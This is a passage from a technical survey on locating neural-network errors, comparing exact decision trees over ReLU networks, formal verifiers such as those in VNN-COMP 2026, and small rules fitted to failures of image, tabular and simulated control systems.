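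Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposes defining robustness over the images a generative model can produce, because boxes around test images cover only a finite set of examples. Fijalkow also uses this approach to build realistic adversarial examples. The flow model that Abu Zaid and colleagues placed in front of a classifier serves the same purpose. Like the PCA search, this approach can't rule out errors on images the generator doesn't produce.

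Replacing the PCA that Nolte and colleagues put in front of a classifier with an autoencoder would make it harder to get a guarantee for every pixel change. The theorem would need a number L such that pixel changes of at most ε never move any part of the code by more than Lε. For PCA, L is the largest l1 norm, which is easy to compute. A neural encoder's L could be very large, because tiny pixel changes may alter the code a lot. Finding a good value of L would also mean analysing another network with 784 inputs, which the reduction was supposed to avoid.

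*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) narrows the search much further, to the images that a generator produces along a straight line between two codes. Certain generative models appear to change an image in an understandable way along such a line, so researchers can use these images to test whether a detector for some attribute stays correct as the image changes. The test relies on the generator, since a wrong answer might result from an error in the generated image rather than in the detector.

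*Generate and Verify* (2020) builds a decoder that turns coordinates with predefined meanings into 16 × 16 images. It attaches the decoder to the network under test and uses a verifier to check the combination on infinite sets of images. It contrasts this with earlier work that drew meaningless random codes and could test only finitely many images. Because the coordinates have meanings, a developer can describe a failure in terms of the scene. But someone has to decide beforehand which properties of the scene matter, and the verifier can't find errors caused by anything else.

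### Whether a person can read the reduced regions

In an exact tree over six PCA components, each test has six weights instead of 784, so the tree is shorter to print. A reader still has to know what each component stands for. Nolte and colleagues showed the first six MNIST components as images, with positive entries in red and negative ones in blue. They did not test whether readers can interpret a condition such as "the third number is above 0.4".

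The shorter tests also hide the original complexity rather than removing it. A test a₁c₁ + … + aₖcₖ ≤ b on the code is equivalent to a test on the pixels with the weights

a₁p₁ + … + aₖpₖ,

which is again a list of 784 numbers. We could display this list as a single image, a kind of template, and the test would measure how strongly the input matches it. That might be readable for one test, but an error region usually has several, and the reader would have to imagine all the inputs that match some templates and not others.

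A plot avoids this difficulty when there are only two components. Nolte and colleagues plotted the box around the 9 with correctly classified codes in yellow and errors in black, which shows how close the 9 is to the errors and how far the errors extend. Each straight-sided piece in the plot corresponds to one path in the tree. With six components, no single plot can show the whole region. A developer could decode points from different parts of the region and look at the images. That would again mean inspecting examples, but the tree would show which ones belong to the same region.

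Components also change when the data do. If the data vary about equally along two components, a few new images can rotate both. The sign of every component is also arbitrary. A rule about "the fifth component" can therefore stop describing the same region when a developer recomputes PCA, even if the network and its errors stay the same. Tracking an error region over time requires storing the components along with the rule.

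PCA usually makes explanations of tabular data harder to read because each component mixes named inputs such as age and income. Schlüter's loan plots are easy to understand because their axes are age and income. If the horizontal axis were 0.8 × age + 0.6 × income, with both inputs rescaled to comparable units, the boundary could be just as exact, but an applicant or loan officer would struggle to interpret it.

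## Experiments with exact trees, and comparison with formal verifiers

The theorems about exact trees hold for ReLU networks of any size, but they don't show how large the trees get in practice or what their error regions look like. The Dortmund group has built exact trees for digits, clothing images and census data, always with very small networks. Formal verifiers usually check only whether a set of inputs contains any error, but they can handle networks thousands of times larger.

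### Handwritten digits

For their MNIST case study, Nolte and colleagues trained networks with five layers of ten neurons to classify digits from their PCA codes. Average test accuracy was about 46% with two components, 74% with six, and 91% with all 784 pixels. Good MNIST classifiers exceed 99%. Accuracy reached 90% with about a tenth of the original dimensions, so PCA reduces accuracy only slightly if enough components remain. But they report tree sizes only for two and six components, where accuracy drops much more.

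The two-dimensional example is the 9 from the previous section, which lies close to a region of inputs labelled 5. The tree for the box of radius 0.3 around its code has 51 nodes. Its leaves record only whether the network classifies an input as 9, which keeps the tree smaller than one that names all ten classes. To find the adversarial image, Nolte and colleagues chose a path that ends in "not 9" and looked for a point that satisfies all the inequalities along it. The point they found lies in a linear region next to the one that contains the 9. This shows that the method works, but a network that misclassifies more than half of the test images is likely to have errors close to many of the images it classifies correctly.

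For six dimensions they used a different image, a 1, and the tree had about 4,600 nodes. They consider this manageable for a computer but a sign of the expected explosion in size. The second tree is about 90 times as large as the first, but the image and the network also changed, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the added dimensions. They do not report how much of the box around the 1 the network misclassified.

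### Clothing images

Schlüter used a network that takes full images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset with the same format as MNIST but showing ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags. The network had three hidden layers of 15 neurons and classified 84.9% of test images correctly.

He first ran a one-step attack on 50,000 training images. The attack moves each image by ε = 0.01 in the direction that most quickly increases the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, and keeps background pixels black. It produced 111 adversarial examples, about one for every 450 images. Here ε limits the straight-line length of the whole change, which is much stricter than allowing every pixel to change by 0.01. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, a change of this length is less than a tenth of a grey level per pixel, so the 111 images must have been almost on a decision boundary already. A stronger attack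 or a larger ε would probably have found many more.

Schlüter then built exact trees for two-dimensional slices through some of these adversarial examples. One axis of each slice is the attack direction and the other is the first principal component of the dataset. The plots extend up to two units from the adversarial example along each axis, which is 200 times the length of the attack, although limits on pixel brightness cut some plots short. In the four slices he shows, the attack direction leads into wide regions where the network misclassifies the image. It labels versions of a dress as a T-shirt or shirt, an ankle boot as a sneaker, a shirt as a pullover or coat, and a coat as a bag or trousers.

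Unlike a search along sampled rays, an exact plot can't miss a thin strip of correct answers, so these slices are good evidence that some errors found by attacks belong to large regions. It isn't surprising that the regions are long in this particular direction, because the scores change at a constant rate inside one linear region. A direction that favours "T-shirt" over "dress" therefore keeps doing so at least until the input enters another linear region. It is unclear how far out these answers still count as errors. A change of length 2 is about 18 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly. Schlüter inspected sample images around each plot and judged the changes to be subtle or imperceptible, but he did not ask other people to label them.

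### Tree sizes after pruning

Schlüter also measured how well pruning works on 3,000 networks. He trained the networks, which had two to four layers of 5 to 20 neurons, on six tabular datasets with 4 to 30 inputs. He built each tree layer by layer and removed the impossible paths after every layer. At each level of the tree, he recorded the share of new nodes that survived. If all survive, the tree doubles in size at that level, and if half survive, it stays the same size.

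Every architecture had impossible paths, and they became more common deeper in the tree. In the first hidden layer, they occurred only when the layer had more neurons than inputs, as expected from the geometry of cutting a space with flat surfaces. Narrow layers also led to more impossible paths in later layers. If a layer reduces its input to two dimensions, the layers after it can't recover the lost dimensions, so many combinations of neuron states become impossible.

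Even moderate pruning at each level makes the tree much smaller. If 60% of new nodes survive at every level, the tree grows by a factor of 1.2 per level instead of 2, and after 30 levels it has about 240 leaves instead of a billion. But pruning works best with few inputs and narrow layers, which are uncommon in image classifiers.

The network that predicts incomes from census data has four hidden layers of ten neurons each and an accuracy of 83.5%. Its 40 ReLUs allow 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², paths. Schlüter built one tree for each recorded sex within the box described earlier, which leaves six inputs free. He then subtracted one tree from the other to find every region where the prediction depends on sex.

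| Tree | Free inputs | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, box around a 9 | 2 | 51 |
| MNIST, box around a 1 | 6 | about 4,600 |
| Census, sex set to female | 6 | 10,789 |
| Census, sex set to male | 6 | 81,803 |
| Census, difference between the two | 6 | 808,713 |

The unpruned tree would have about 2.2 trillion nodes, so pruning reduced it by a factor of 27 million for men and 204 million for women. The difference tree could have had as many as 882 million nodes, the product of the two pruned trees' sizes, but it had less than a thousandth of that.

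The tree for men is more than seven times as large as the tree for women, even though both describe the same network in the same box, with only the value of one attribute changed. A tree's size would therefore be hard to guess from the network's architecture alone.

None of the census trees is small enough to read, so Schlüter used a program to search for the plots most worth looking at. For the 1,314 people in the test set whose prediction changed with their recorded sex, the program ranked the two-attribute slices described earlier by the area affected. The affected area reached 72% in the most extreme slice favouring men, compared with 6.85% in the most extreme slice favouring women. The search found this disparity even though he had trained the network with the usual remedy, an extra term meant to reduce unequal treatment. Searching a large exact tree this way seems more realistic than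 reading it from the root.

### Trees built only where there are data

RENTT, the method of Monke and colleagues, produces much smaller trees by leaving most branches out. It runs the training data through the network, records which patterns of active neurons occur, and builds only the branches for those patterns. Monke and colleagues compared it with ECDT, the exact algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2020, on three small tabular datasets. They trained ten networks of each size and used a workstation with 96 GB of memory.

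They fitted power laws to the results for the larger networks. RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden neurons to the power 1.3 to 1.5, and its memory use to the power 1.7 to 1.9. ECDT's exponents were about 19 for time and 8.6 for memory. Extrapolating to 10,000 neurons, they estimate that RENTT would need between 3 and 30 minutes and between 31 and 630 GB of memory, while ECDT would need more than 10⁴⁹ years. The ECDT estimate is probably far too low, because a complete tree can double in size with every added neuron, and exponential growth eventually exceeds any power law.

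RENTT is faster largely because it builds only leaves that contain at least one training example. A tree for the 150 flowers of the Iris dataset therefore has at most 150 leaves, however many neurons the network has. Within the linear regions that the tree covers, its output matches the network's up to rounding. The tree has no branch for an input whose pattern of active neurons did not occur in the training data, unless a user adds one.

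This is a serious limitation for finding adversarial examples, which may well lie in linear regions that contain no training data. The misread 9 was in a neighbouring linear region, which a tree built around the original 9 alone would have left out. A developer could run an attack first and give RENTT the adversarial images along with the training data. The tree would then exactly describe the linear region around each known failure, but it couldn't show that there are no other failures. Monke and colleagues also expect scaling problems on image tasks.

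### What small networks and selected images can't show

The image experiments cover a 9, a 1 and four items of clothing. We can't estimate from these how often a network has errors near an image, how large a typical error region is, or how many leaves a typical box needs. That would require building trees for a random sample of test images and reporting every result, including the trees that were too large to finish.

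Larger networks might also behave differently. The Fashion-MNIST network has 45 hidden neurons and about 12,400 weights, nearly all of them in its first layer. A wide network has more neurons that can change state inside a box, and fewer impossible paths. But a larger network that has learned its task well may keep the same class throughout most small boxes, so the final tree would be a single node. The difficulty would then be the size of the intermediate trees, which these experiments don't measure for large networks.

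None of the image experiments compared exact trees with another method of finding the same errors. For Fashion-MNIST, an ordinary attack had already found the adversarial examples, and the trees added only the regions around those examples. We therefore don't know how many failures a tree would find that a good attack would miss.

### How verifiers avoid building the whole tree

A formal verifier takes a requirement, such as "every input in this box gets class 0", and searches for a proof or a counterexample. Most leading verifiers combine over-approximation with branch and bound.

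Over-approximation means calculating a range that certainly contains every possible output but may be wider than necessary. For example, the network from earlier sections computes |x₁ − x₂| as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and assigns class 1 if the result is at least 0.5. In the box of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0.5), both inputs range from 0.3 to 0.7. Each neuron therefore receives a value between −0.4 and 0.4, and its output after the ReLU is between 0 and 0.4. Adding the two output ranges gives a range from 0 to 0.8. This includes values above 0.5, so the verifier can't yet prove that every input in the box gets class 0. The true maximum is 0.4, and the calculation overestimates it because the two neurons can't both have positive outputs for the same input, which adding the ranges doesn't take into account.

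Branch and bound then splits the problem into two cases. The second neuron is off if x₁ − x₂ is positive, and the first is off otherwise. The output is at most 0.4 in both cases, which satisfies the requirement and completes the proof. If a case had remained unclear, the verifier would have split it again, on another neuron or on the range of an input.

These splits can be the same tests that an exact tree contains, and Nolte and colleagues classify their method as a tree search of this kind. But a verifier stops exploring a branch as soon as the bounds settle it, even if hundreds of neurons below could still change state, and it ends the whole search at the first counterexample, whereas construction of an exact tree has to continue until every leaf is known. Over-approximation without splitting is faster still, but when it fails we can't tell whether the network has an error or the bounds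 were too loose.

### The size of networks that verifiers handle

The best evidence on current verifiers comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Thirteen tools took part, none of them a TADS or AffTree program. The main track had 3,373 tasks, many with a time limit of two minutes or less. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organisers counted one of its results as incorrect.

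Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 tasks. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Strong verifiers have evidently become much easier to build, and the same may be true of better software for exact trees.

The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest, VGGNet-16, was an image classifier with 150,528 input values and roughly 11,000 times as many weights as Schlüter's Fashion-MNIST network. These sizes describe the tasks the organisers set, and the totals don't show how many tasks the tools settled for each network. VGGNet-16 had only 18 tasks, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel. The two vision transformers that classified CIFAR-10 images had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights.

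The people who contribute tasks often remove the easy ones, so the 94% is also not a success rate for ordinary images. For the two CIFAR-10 transformers, they removed images on which an attack succeeded or a simple verifier found a proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that runs one standard attack and then calculates bounds without any splitting, still settled 1,551 tasks in the main track, which shows how much this filtering matters.

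Results for whole test sets are more informative. One contributor ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided, or 5%. For one CIFAR-10 network, it proved that 66% of test images were classified correctly and would remain so if every colour value changed by up to 2/255. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 84%. The contributor had trained these networks to be robust and easier to verify, so a normally trained network of the same size would probably do much worse. No experiment with exact trees has provided a rate over a full test set.

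The organisers also now run every counterexample in one fixed software environment, because rounding can make the verifier and the program that runs the network assign different classes to a point very close to a decision boundary. A counterexample that works only with a tolerance of 0.0001 in the outputs still earns points, but it doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. Rounding affects exact trees too, because the linear program that finds the nearest adversarial example in a tree usually returns a point exactly on a boundary, where rounding matters most. A developer should move that point slightly into the error region and run it through the real network before relying on it.

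### Verifiers that return regions

A competition task needs only one counterexample, but some methods describe a set of them. An inner approximation contains only errors but may omit some, while an outer approximation contains every error but may also include correctly classified inputs.

The triangle of errors from the earlier example shows the difference. It is right-angled and fills 3.1% of the box of radius 0.1 around (0.2, 0.55). The largest upright rectangle inside the triangle is a square with sides of 0.025, which fills 1.6% of the box. The smallest upright rectangle around it is a square with sides of 0.05, which fills 6.25%. The network is therefore wrong on at least 1.6% of the box and right on at least 93.75%.

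The provably adversarial boxes that PARADE finds for CIFAR-10 networks are inner approximations of the set of unsafe inputs. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, computes an outer approximation by repeatedly tightening an enclosure of the unsafe inputs, and uses it to focus the search where errors could still exist. CORA came sixth in the main track and settled 1,776 tasks.

Axis-aligned boxes fit slanted boundaries badly, and the fit gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the errors fill one corner of a ten-dimensional box, cut off by a flat boundary that crosses every edge at the same distance from the corner. The smallest box around the errors then has 10!, or about 3.6 million, times their volume, and the largest box inside them covers only 0.04% of it. Adding a single linear inequality to the original box's bounds would describe the region exactly.

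Preimage approximation therefore uses general polyhedra. The preimage of a class is the set of all inputs that the network assigns to it. Let F(x) be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class. Verifiers that work by linear bound propagation, as α,β-CROWN does, can calculate affine functions L and U such that

L(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in the box.

Every input with L(x) > 0 is an error, so these inputs form an inner approximation. Any input assigned this wrong class must have U(x) ≥ 0, so the inputs with U(x) ≥ 0 form an outer approximation. With ten classes, we repeat this for each of the nine wrong ones. If the gap between L and U is too wide, we can split the box or fix the state of a neuron and calculate new bounds for each part.

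We can stop this process at any time and both approximations remain valid. If we continue until each part lies within one linear region, L and U can both equal F, and we get the same polyhedra as from an exact tree. In the triangle example this happens immediately, because neither neuron changes state inside the box. A preimage approximation can be much shorter than an exact tree when a rough outline is enough, but an accurate outline of a complicated region may need as many pieces as an exact tree.

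NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can compute and display the complete set of counterexamples to a requirement. It follows the input set through the network layer by layer and divides it wherever a ReLU could be either on or off. Each piece keeps its linear constraints, so NNV can trace pieces with wrong outputs back to the inputs that produced them. Nolte and colleagues call a complete description of all adversarial examples a "unique power" of TADS, but NNV gives the same guarantee for networks it can analyse exactly. Like TADS, it has trouble scaling to larger networks. In the competition, its developers began with random testing, then moved on to either an over-approximation or exact analysis, depending on the size of the network and its input.

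Counting a network's errors is harder than finding one. One set of competition tasks turns logical formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Each network's counterexamples are exactly the true/false assignments that satisfy its formula, so counting them means counting the formula's solutions, which is #P-hard. Listing them could also be infeasible, since 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Each counterexample is a single point with no volume, so random sampling would almost certainly find none.

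For larger networks, NNV offers a probabilistic guarantee of the kind Hashemi and colleagues developed. This guarantee does not give the number of errors or identify the inputs that cause them.

### What an exact tree still adds

Verifiers have largely overtaken exact trees for proving robustness, and Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that TADS do not scale as well. Other methods can now also describe an error region completely. But a single exact tree, once built, can give the nearest error for every wrong class, the boundaries on any slice and the inequalities that separate two regions, while a verifier usually has to start again for each new question.

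Trees are also useful for comparing functions. The 2026 competition introduced a new version of its specification language that can express properties of several networks at once. A tool that supports this version could check whether two versions of a network ever disagree, or whether changing a person's recorded sex can change the prediction. It would normally return either a proof that this cannot happen or one example where it does. Schlüter's difference tree instead contains every region of disagreement in the chosen box.

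These advantages matter most for networks with few inputs. ACAS Xu, a standard verification benchmark, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has only five inputs but 300 neurons, several times as many as the census network, so building an exact tree could be difficult even for these unless the input set is small. For image classifiers, it would be sensible to use a verifier to rule out most of the box and build an exact tree only for the rest. None of the experiments described here combined the two methods this way.

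Verifiers can also check a surrogate that is not exact. In another competition benchmark, LinearizeNN, the contributors approximated a network that steers a taxiing aircraft with a set of affine models, each for its own part of the input space. The verifier has to prove that the network's output y satisfies

Ax + b + l ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + u

for every input x in that part, where Ax + b is the affine model and l and u are fixed error margins. The networks have about 203,000 weights but only four inputs.

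The same idea could help to locate classification errors. Suppose a short affine formula g(x) approximates the correct class's score minus its closest rival's, and a verifier proves that the approximation is never off by more than m. Then the network is right wherever g(x) > m and wrong wherever g(x) < −m, so only inputs with −m ≤ g(x) ≤ m need further checking. Such a surrogate could be far shorter than an exact tree and still carry a guarantee. It would only be useful if m were small compared with the typical size of g, which depends on how close to affine the network is in that part of the input space.

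## Experiments with small trees and rules fitted to a network's errors

When a developer cannot obtain an exact tree, they can collect examples of the network's errors and fit a small tree or a few rules that separate them from its correct answers. The result is only an estimate, so they need to test it on inputs not used to fit it.

### The fitting procedure

The developer samples inputs from the region of interest, such as a test set or the ε-box around an image, then runs the network on each input, or on a perturbed version of it, and labels the input "error" or "correct". A standard algorithm then fits a decision tree that predicts this label. At each node, the algorithm tries many features and thresholds and keeps the test that best separates errors from correct answers. The developer stops the tree after a few levels and keeps the leaves where errors are common. The tests on the path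 to such a leaf form a rule, for example "the scene is dark and the car is close", and the inputs that satisfy the rule are the estimated error region.

Two measures defined by Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, help to decide which leaves to keep. A leaf's error rate is the share of its inputs that the network gets wrong. Its coverage is the share of all the network's errors that fall in the leaf. The base rate is the error rate over the whole sample, and a leaf's lift is its error rate divided by the base rate. If the sample has N inputs and E errors, and the leaf has n inputs and e errors, then

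error rate = e/n, coverage = e/E, lift = (e/n) / (E/N).

Here is an invented example with 1,000 inputs and 200 errors, so the base rate is 20%.

| Leaf | Inputs | Errors | Error rate | Coverage | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 120 | 48% | 60% | 2.4 |
| B | 745 | 75 | 10% | 37.5% | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 100% | 2.5% | 5.0 |

Leaf A is the most useful because it contains 60% of the errors but only a quarter of the inputs. Lift also equals coverage divided by the leaf's share of the inputs, so leaf A's lift is 60% / 25% = 2.4. Leaf C has the highest lift, but that may be due to chance. If the true error rate there were 50%, all five of its inputs would be errors one time in 32, and an algorithm that tries hundreds of thresholds will easily find such a group. Ordinary classification accuracy would be a poor measure of this tree. The network classifies most inputs in leaf A correctly,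 so the tree would predict "correct" there and miss 60% of the errors.

Singla and colleagues score a whole tree by averaging the error rates of its leaves, weighted by each leaf's coverage. The example tree scores 0.35, compared with a base rate of 0.20. However, even a tree that splits the inputs at random can't score below the base rate, so a small improvement means little. A tree fitted to randomly shuffled labels would be a better baseline.

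Like fidelity, all these measures depend on the sample. Adding attacked images, for example, raises the base rate.

### Why slanted boundaries turn into staircases

Most tree-fitting programs build trees that test one feature at a time, which keeps each test readable. With two features, each test splits the input space along a horizontal or vertical line, so the tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a series of steps.

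Suppose the network errs on the half of a unit square that lies above the diagonal. A single slanted test, x₂ > x₁, would identify this region exactly. A tree with axis-aligned splits can approximate it by dividing the square into k vertical strips and cutting each strip horizontally at the height where the diagonal crosses its centre. This mislabels two triangles in each strip, with a total area of 1/(4k) across all strips. A tree with three levels has room for four strips, so it mislabels 6.25% of the square. Reducing this to 1% takes 25 strips, which require 50 leaves and six levels.

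The number of columns needed rises steeply as more features matter. With ten features, a staircase with four steps along each of nine of them needs 4⁹, or about 262,000, columns.

The problem is worse for images. In the earlier example of a flat boundary crossing an MNIST box, the average pixel has to move half of its permitted distance before the class changes. If each test on a path halves the range of one pixel, the path must test all 784 pixels before the average input in the leaf reaches the boundary. A tree with three levels tests at most three pixels on any path, so it can barely describe this error region.

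Researchers therefore rarely fit small trees to raw pixels. Most of the experiments below use more meaningful features, or systems with only a few inputs.

### Trees over the features of a robust network

Singla and colleagues built a tool called Barlow to explain the errors of ImageNet classifiers. Barlow represents each image by the activations in the last hidden layer of a separate, adversarially trained network, whose features are easier to visualise than those of an ordinary network. For each feature, the tool shows the images that activate it most, heatmaps of the areas that activate it, and copies of the images altered to strengthen it. A person can then name the feature, for example "buckle".

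The researchers analysed each class separately, grouping images either by true label, to find what the network misses, or by the network's prediction, to find false alarms. Within each group, Barlow selected the 20 features that carried the most information about whether the network errs and fitted a tree with at most three levels.

The table shows some one-level trees for a standard ResNet-50 classifier, with images grouped by true label. Each leaf contains the images in which the named feature is weak or absent.

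| True label | Weak or absent feature | Base rate | Leaf error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | buckle | 31% | 42% | 64% |
| Tiger cat | close-up of the face | 50% | 88% | 45% |
| Hog | pinkish animal | 33% | 68% | 78% |
| Baseball | stitching | 11% | 30% | 97% |

The baseball leaf contains about a third of the baseball images and nearly all of the errors, so a single test locates the problem quite well. Rules this strong don't exist for every class. Singla and colleagues checked whether the most important leaf for each class had an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the base rate and covered at least 20% of the errors. With one-level trees, the leaf met both criteria for 60% of the 1,000 classes when they grouped images by label and 21% when they grouped them by prediction. With three levels, these figures rose to 90% and 65%.

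The errors were on natural images, and the rules were compared with the base error rate. Singla and colleagues fitted and scored the trees on the same images. They used the ImageNet training set because it has about 1,300 images per class, compared with 50 in the validation set. Chance is still unlikely to explain the results for the one-level rules. The purse leaf contains roughly 600 images, so its error rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, and it exceeds the base rate by eleven points. Results for the smaller leaves of three-level trees are more doubtful. The classifier had also been trained on these images, so it may fail on new photographs for other reasons.

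### Rules over scene descriptions and neurons

In simulated images, the features can be named from the start. In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) tested SqueezeDet, a car-detection network, on street scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A short program randomly chose the weather, the time of day and the car's model, colour, position and heading, and the game rendered the scene. The researchers counted an image as an error if the detector's F1 score, which penalises both missed cars and false detections, was 0.8 or lower.

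In one scenario, the detector failed on 34.7% of all images but on 87.2% of those that satisfied the best rule, a lift of 2.5. The rule combined a range of positions, a short distance to the car and a condition on the car's model. These errors were natural, and the rule was again compared with the base rate. A developer can add the rule to the scene program and render new images that satisfy it, so testing on fresh data requires only computing time.

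Kim and colleagues used decision trees and anchors, a method that looks for short conditions under which a model's output almost always stays the same. Anchors require many queries, and running the simulator and detector that often would have been very slow. They therefore fitted a random forest (a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined) to the detector's successes and failures, and ran the anchors method on the forest. The method's statistical guarantee therefore applies to the random forest, not the detector.

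A third option is to use the network's own neurons as features. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that fits trees to the activations in one of a network's layers. For a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, the tool produced a rule for misclassified digits with seven conditions on neuron values. On the training images, every digit that satisfied the rule was misclassified, and the rule covered 50% of the errors. On held-out images, 80% of the digits that satisfied the rule were misclassified, and it covered 30% of the errors.

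A rule for correctly recognised 5s held up much better. Its precision stayed at 100%, and the share of correctly recognised 5s that it covered fell only from 81% to 78%. This is probably because 4,332 training images supported it, while only 54 supported the rule for errors. An accurate network makes few natural errors, so this shortage of data will affect most attempts to fit rules to them. The held-out images probably contained few errors too, so the figures of 80% and 30% are rather uncertain. Even so, an error rate of 80% would be far above the network's overall rate of only a few per cent.

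Prophecy can also pass a rule to a verifier, which tries to prove that every input with the rule's activation pattern gets, say, class 5. If the proof fails, the tool narrows the range of inputs and activations and tries again. The verifier can't prove that all the inputs satisfying a rule are errors, because the correct class is not part of the network. Such a proof would be possible inside a small ε-box, where the correct class is fixed. A single rule can describe several separate pieces of the input space, because inputs that look different can produce similar activations.

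### Failure models for simulated systems

Fitted failure rules have been tested more thoroughly on fresh inputs for systems other than neural networks. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) studied 16 requirements, 15 for simulated aircraft-control systems and one for a system that prioritises internet traffic. They found failures by searching the full range of permitted inputs, not by making small changes to particular ones.

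One run of the traffic system takes about four and a half minutes, so the researchers could not test thousands of inputs. Their method runs the system on an initial sample and trains seven kinds of fast model to predict how clearly a further input would pass or fail. It then uses whichever model is currently most accurate. If the prediction is a clear pass or fail even after allowing for that model's average error, the method accepts it as the label. Otherwise, it runs the real system and retrains the models. In an experiment on 12 fast-running requirements, an average of 1.4% of the labels were wrong. The last step fits a list of if-then rules to all the labelled inputs.

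On new random inputs, the rules were 83% accurate on average. Of the inputs they predicted to fail, 72% did, and the rules covered 88% of all failures. For rules fitted to random tests with a comparable time budget, these last two figures were 57% and 83%. Concentrating the tests near the estimated boundary between passing and failing was less effective, with 62% or 64% of predicted failures correct, depending on the method.

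Jodat and colleagues also compared their method with a version of Alhazen, an earlier tool that repeatedly fits a decision tree and tests new inputs from every leaf. They fitted trees to their own data too, to make the comparison fair. On the four slowest requirements, 76% of their trees' predicted failures were correct, compared with 73% for Alhazen, and coverage was 85% compared with 83%. A much simpler procedure seems to provide most of the benefit. Jodat and colleagues still preferred rule lists to trees because the trees had 40% more rules and 10% more conditions.

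In the traffic system, using sums of features can avoid staircases. One rule predicts failure when the combined traffic in three high-priority classes exceeds 75% of their combined limit. A tree that tests one class at a time would need a three-dimensional staircase to express this. Jodat and colleagues knew that traffic adds up, so they tried all 247 sums of two or more of the eight classes as features. They kept the two sets of features whose rules were more than 80% accurate, so the reported accuracy for this system partly reflects that selection.

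Many of the located regions were not faults. For the autopilot, 47 of 56 rules described conditions that the aircraft's handbook excludes, such as trying to climb with the nose down and little throttle. Recognising this required knowledge of the aircraft, because the rules only describe where failures occur. The initial sample alone produced none of the 47 rules, so the additional tests were necessary.

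### Using a tree to search for rare failures

When errors are very rare, a sample may contain none, and a tree fitted to "error" and "correct" labels has nothing to separate. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, avoid this by labelling each simulated run with the margin by which it satisfies a safety requirement. The margin is negative if the run violates the requirement. For an aircraft that must not hit the ground, the margin is the lowest altitude it reaches.

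Their tool, FLEXIFAL, fits a tree that predicts this margin from the system's starting state and control inputs. It then simulates random new runs from the leaves with a negative predicted margin, or from those with margins closest to zero if none are negative. If the new runs produce too few violations, FLEXIFAL adds the runs to the data and fits the tree again. A developer could do the same for a classifier by using the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The staircase problem would remain, since no single pixel changes that gap much.

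The tree search found violations in 33 of 37 tasks. FLEXIFAL also offers an alternative method, which trains a neural network to imitate the system, attacks the imitation and checks the resulting counterexamples on the real system. This method cannot handle the type of requirement in 13 of the tasks. On the other 24, it succeeded in 14 and the tree search in 23.

Once the tree has found a promising leaf, finding further failures takes few simulations. For a simulated F-16 fighter, finding the first crash took 400 simulations, and finding another 49 took only 100 more. In one navigation task where about 0.07% of random runs were unsafe, the search succeeded in all ten attempts. FLEXIFAL generally needed more simulations than other published tools, although it found violations in two tasks where most of those tools failed.

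The tool tests every selected leaf on fresh simulations, but its aim is to find violations, so the results don't include error rates or coverage for the leaves. Most of the simulated systems are not neural networks. Five tasks use an LSTM, a type of recurrent network for sequences. The tree search found violations in three of them, though in one of the three it succeeded in only five of ten attempts. As in the work of Jodat and colleagues, the search looks for failures anywhere in the permitted range of inputs, not for adversarial examples near an input the system handles correctly.

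### Flagging suspicious credit applications

The insurance study by Renard and colleagues concerns small adversarial changes, but its classifier was a random forest of 200 trees, not a neural network. An insurer can't know the correct label when a customer applies, because a default would only happen later. The researchers therefore fitted their tree to the classifier's decisions rather than its errors.

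Their method draws 1,000 points that the classifier puts in the opposite class from the applicant. It searches the straight line from the applicant to each point for the place where the decision changes, samples new points around those places, and fits a tree with at most five levels. The insurer receives a list of features ranked by importance in that tree. The list omits the tree's thresholds, so the insurer can see which features to check but not where the boundary lies.

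Renard and colleagues measured fidelity on new random points around the applicants in a public German credit dataset. Close to an applicant, the local tree agreed with the classifier more often than an attacker's substitute model did. This advantage disappeared farther away, as one would expect, because the substitute approximates the classifier everywhere.

Renard and colleagues tested fraud detection on a single invented case, in which lowering an applicant's stated age from 47 to 46 turned a rejection into an acceptance. Age ranked third in importance (0.10), behind credit amount (0.43) and credit history (0.28). They argue that the insurer would still check age first, because it is the first feature on the list that a customer could easily misstate. One case can't show how often the method would catch a false statement, or how many honest customers it would inconvenience.

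### Large vision and language models

Small fitted surrogates should be most useful for large models, because nobody could build exact trees for them. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) comes close to what is needed. It predicts the errors of CLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with written class names. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Many of these directions correspond to concepts a person can recognise. The method describes each image by its 300 strongest directions out of 49,152.

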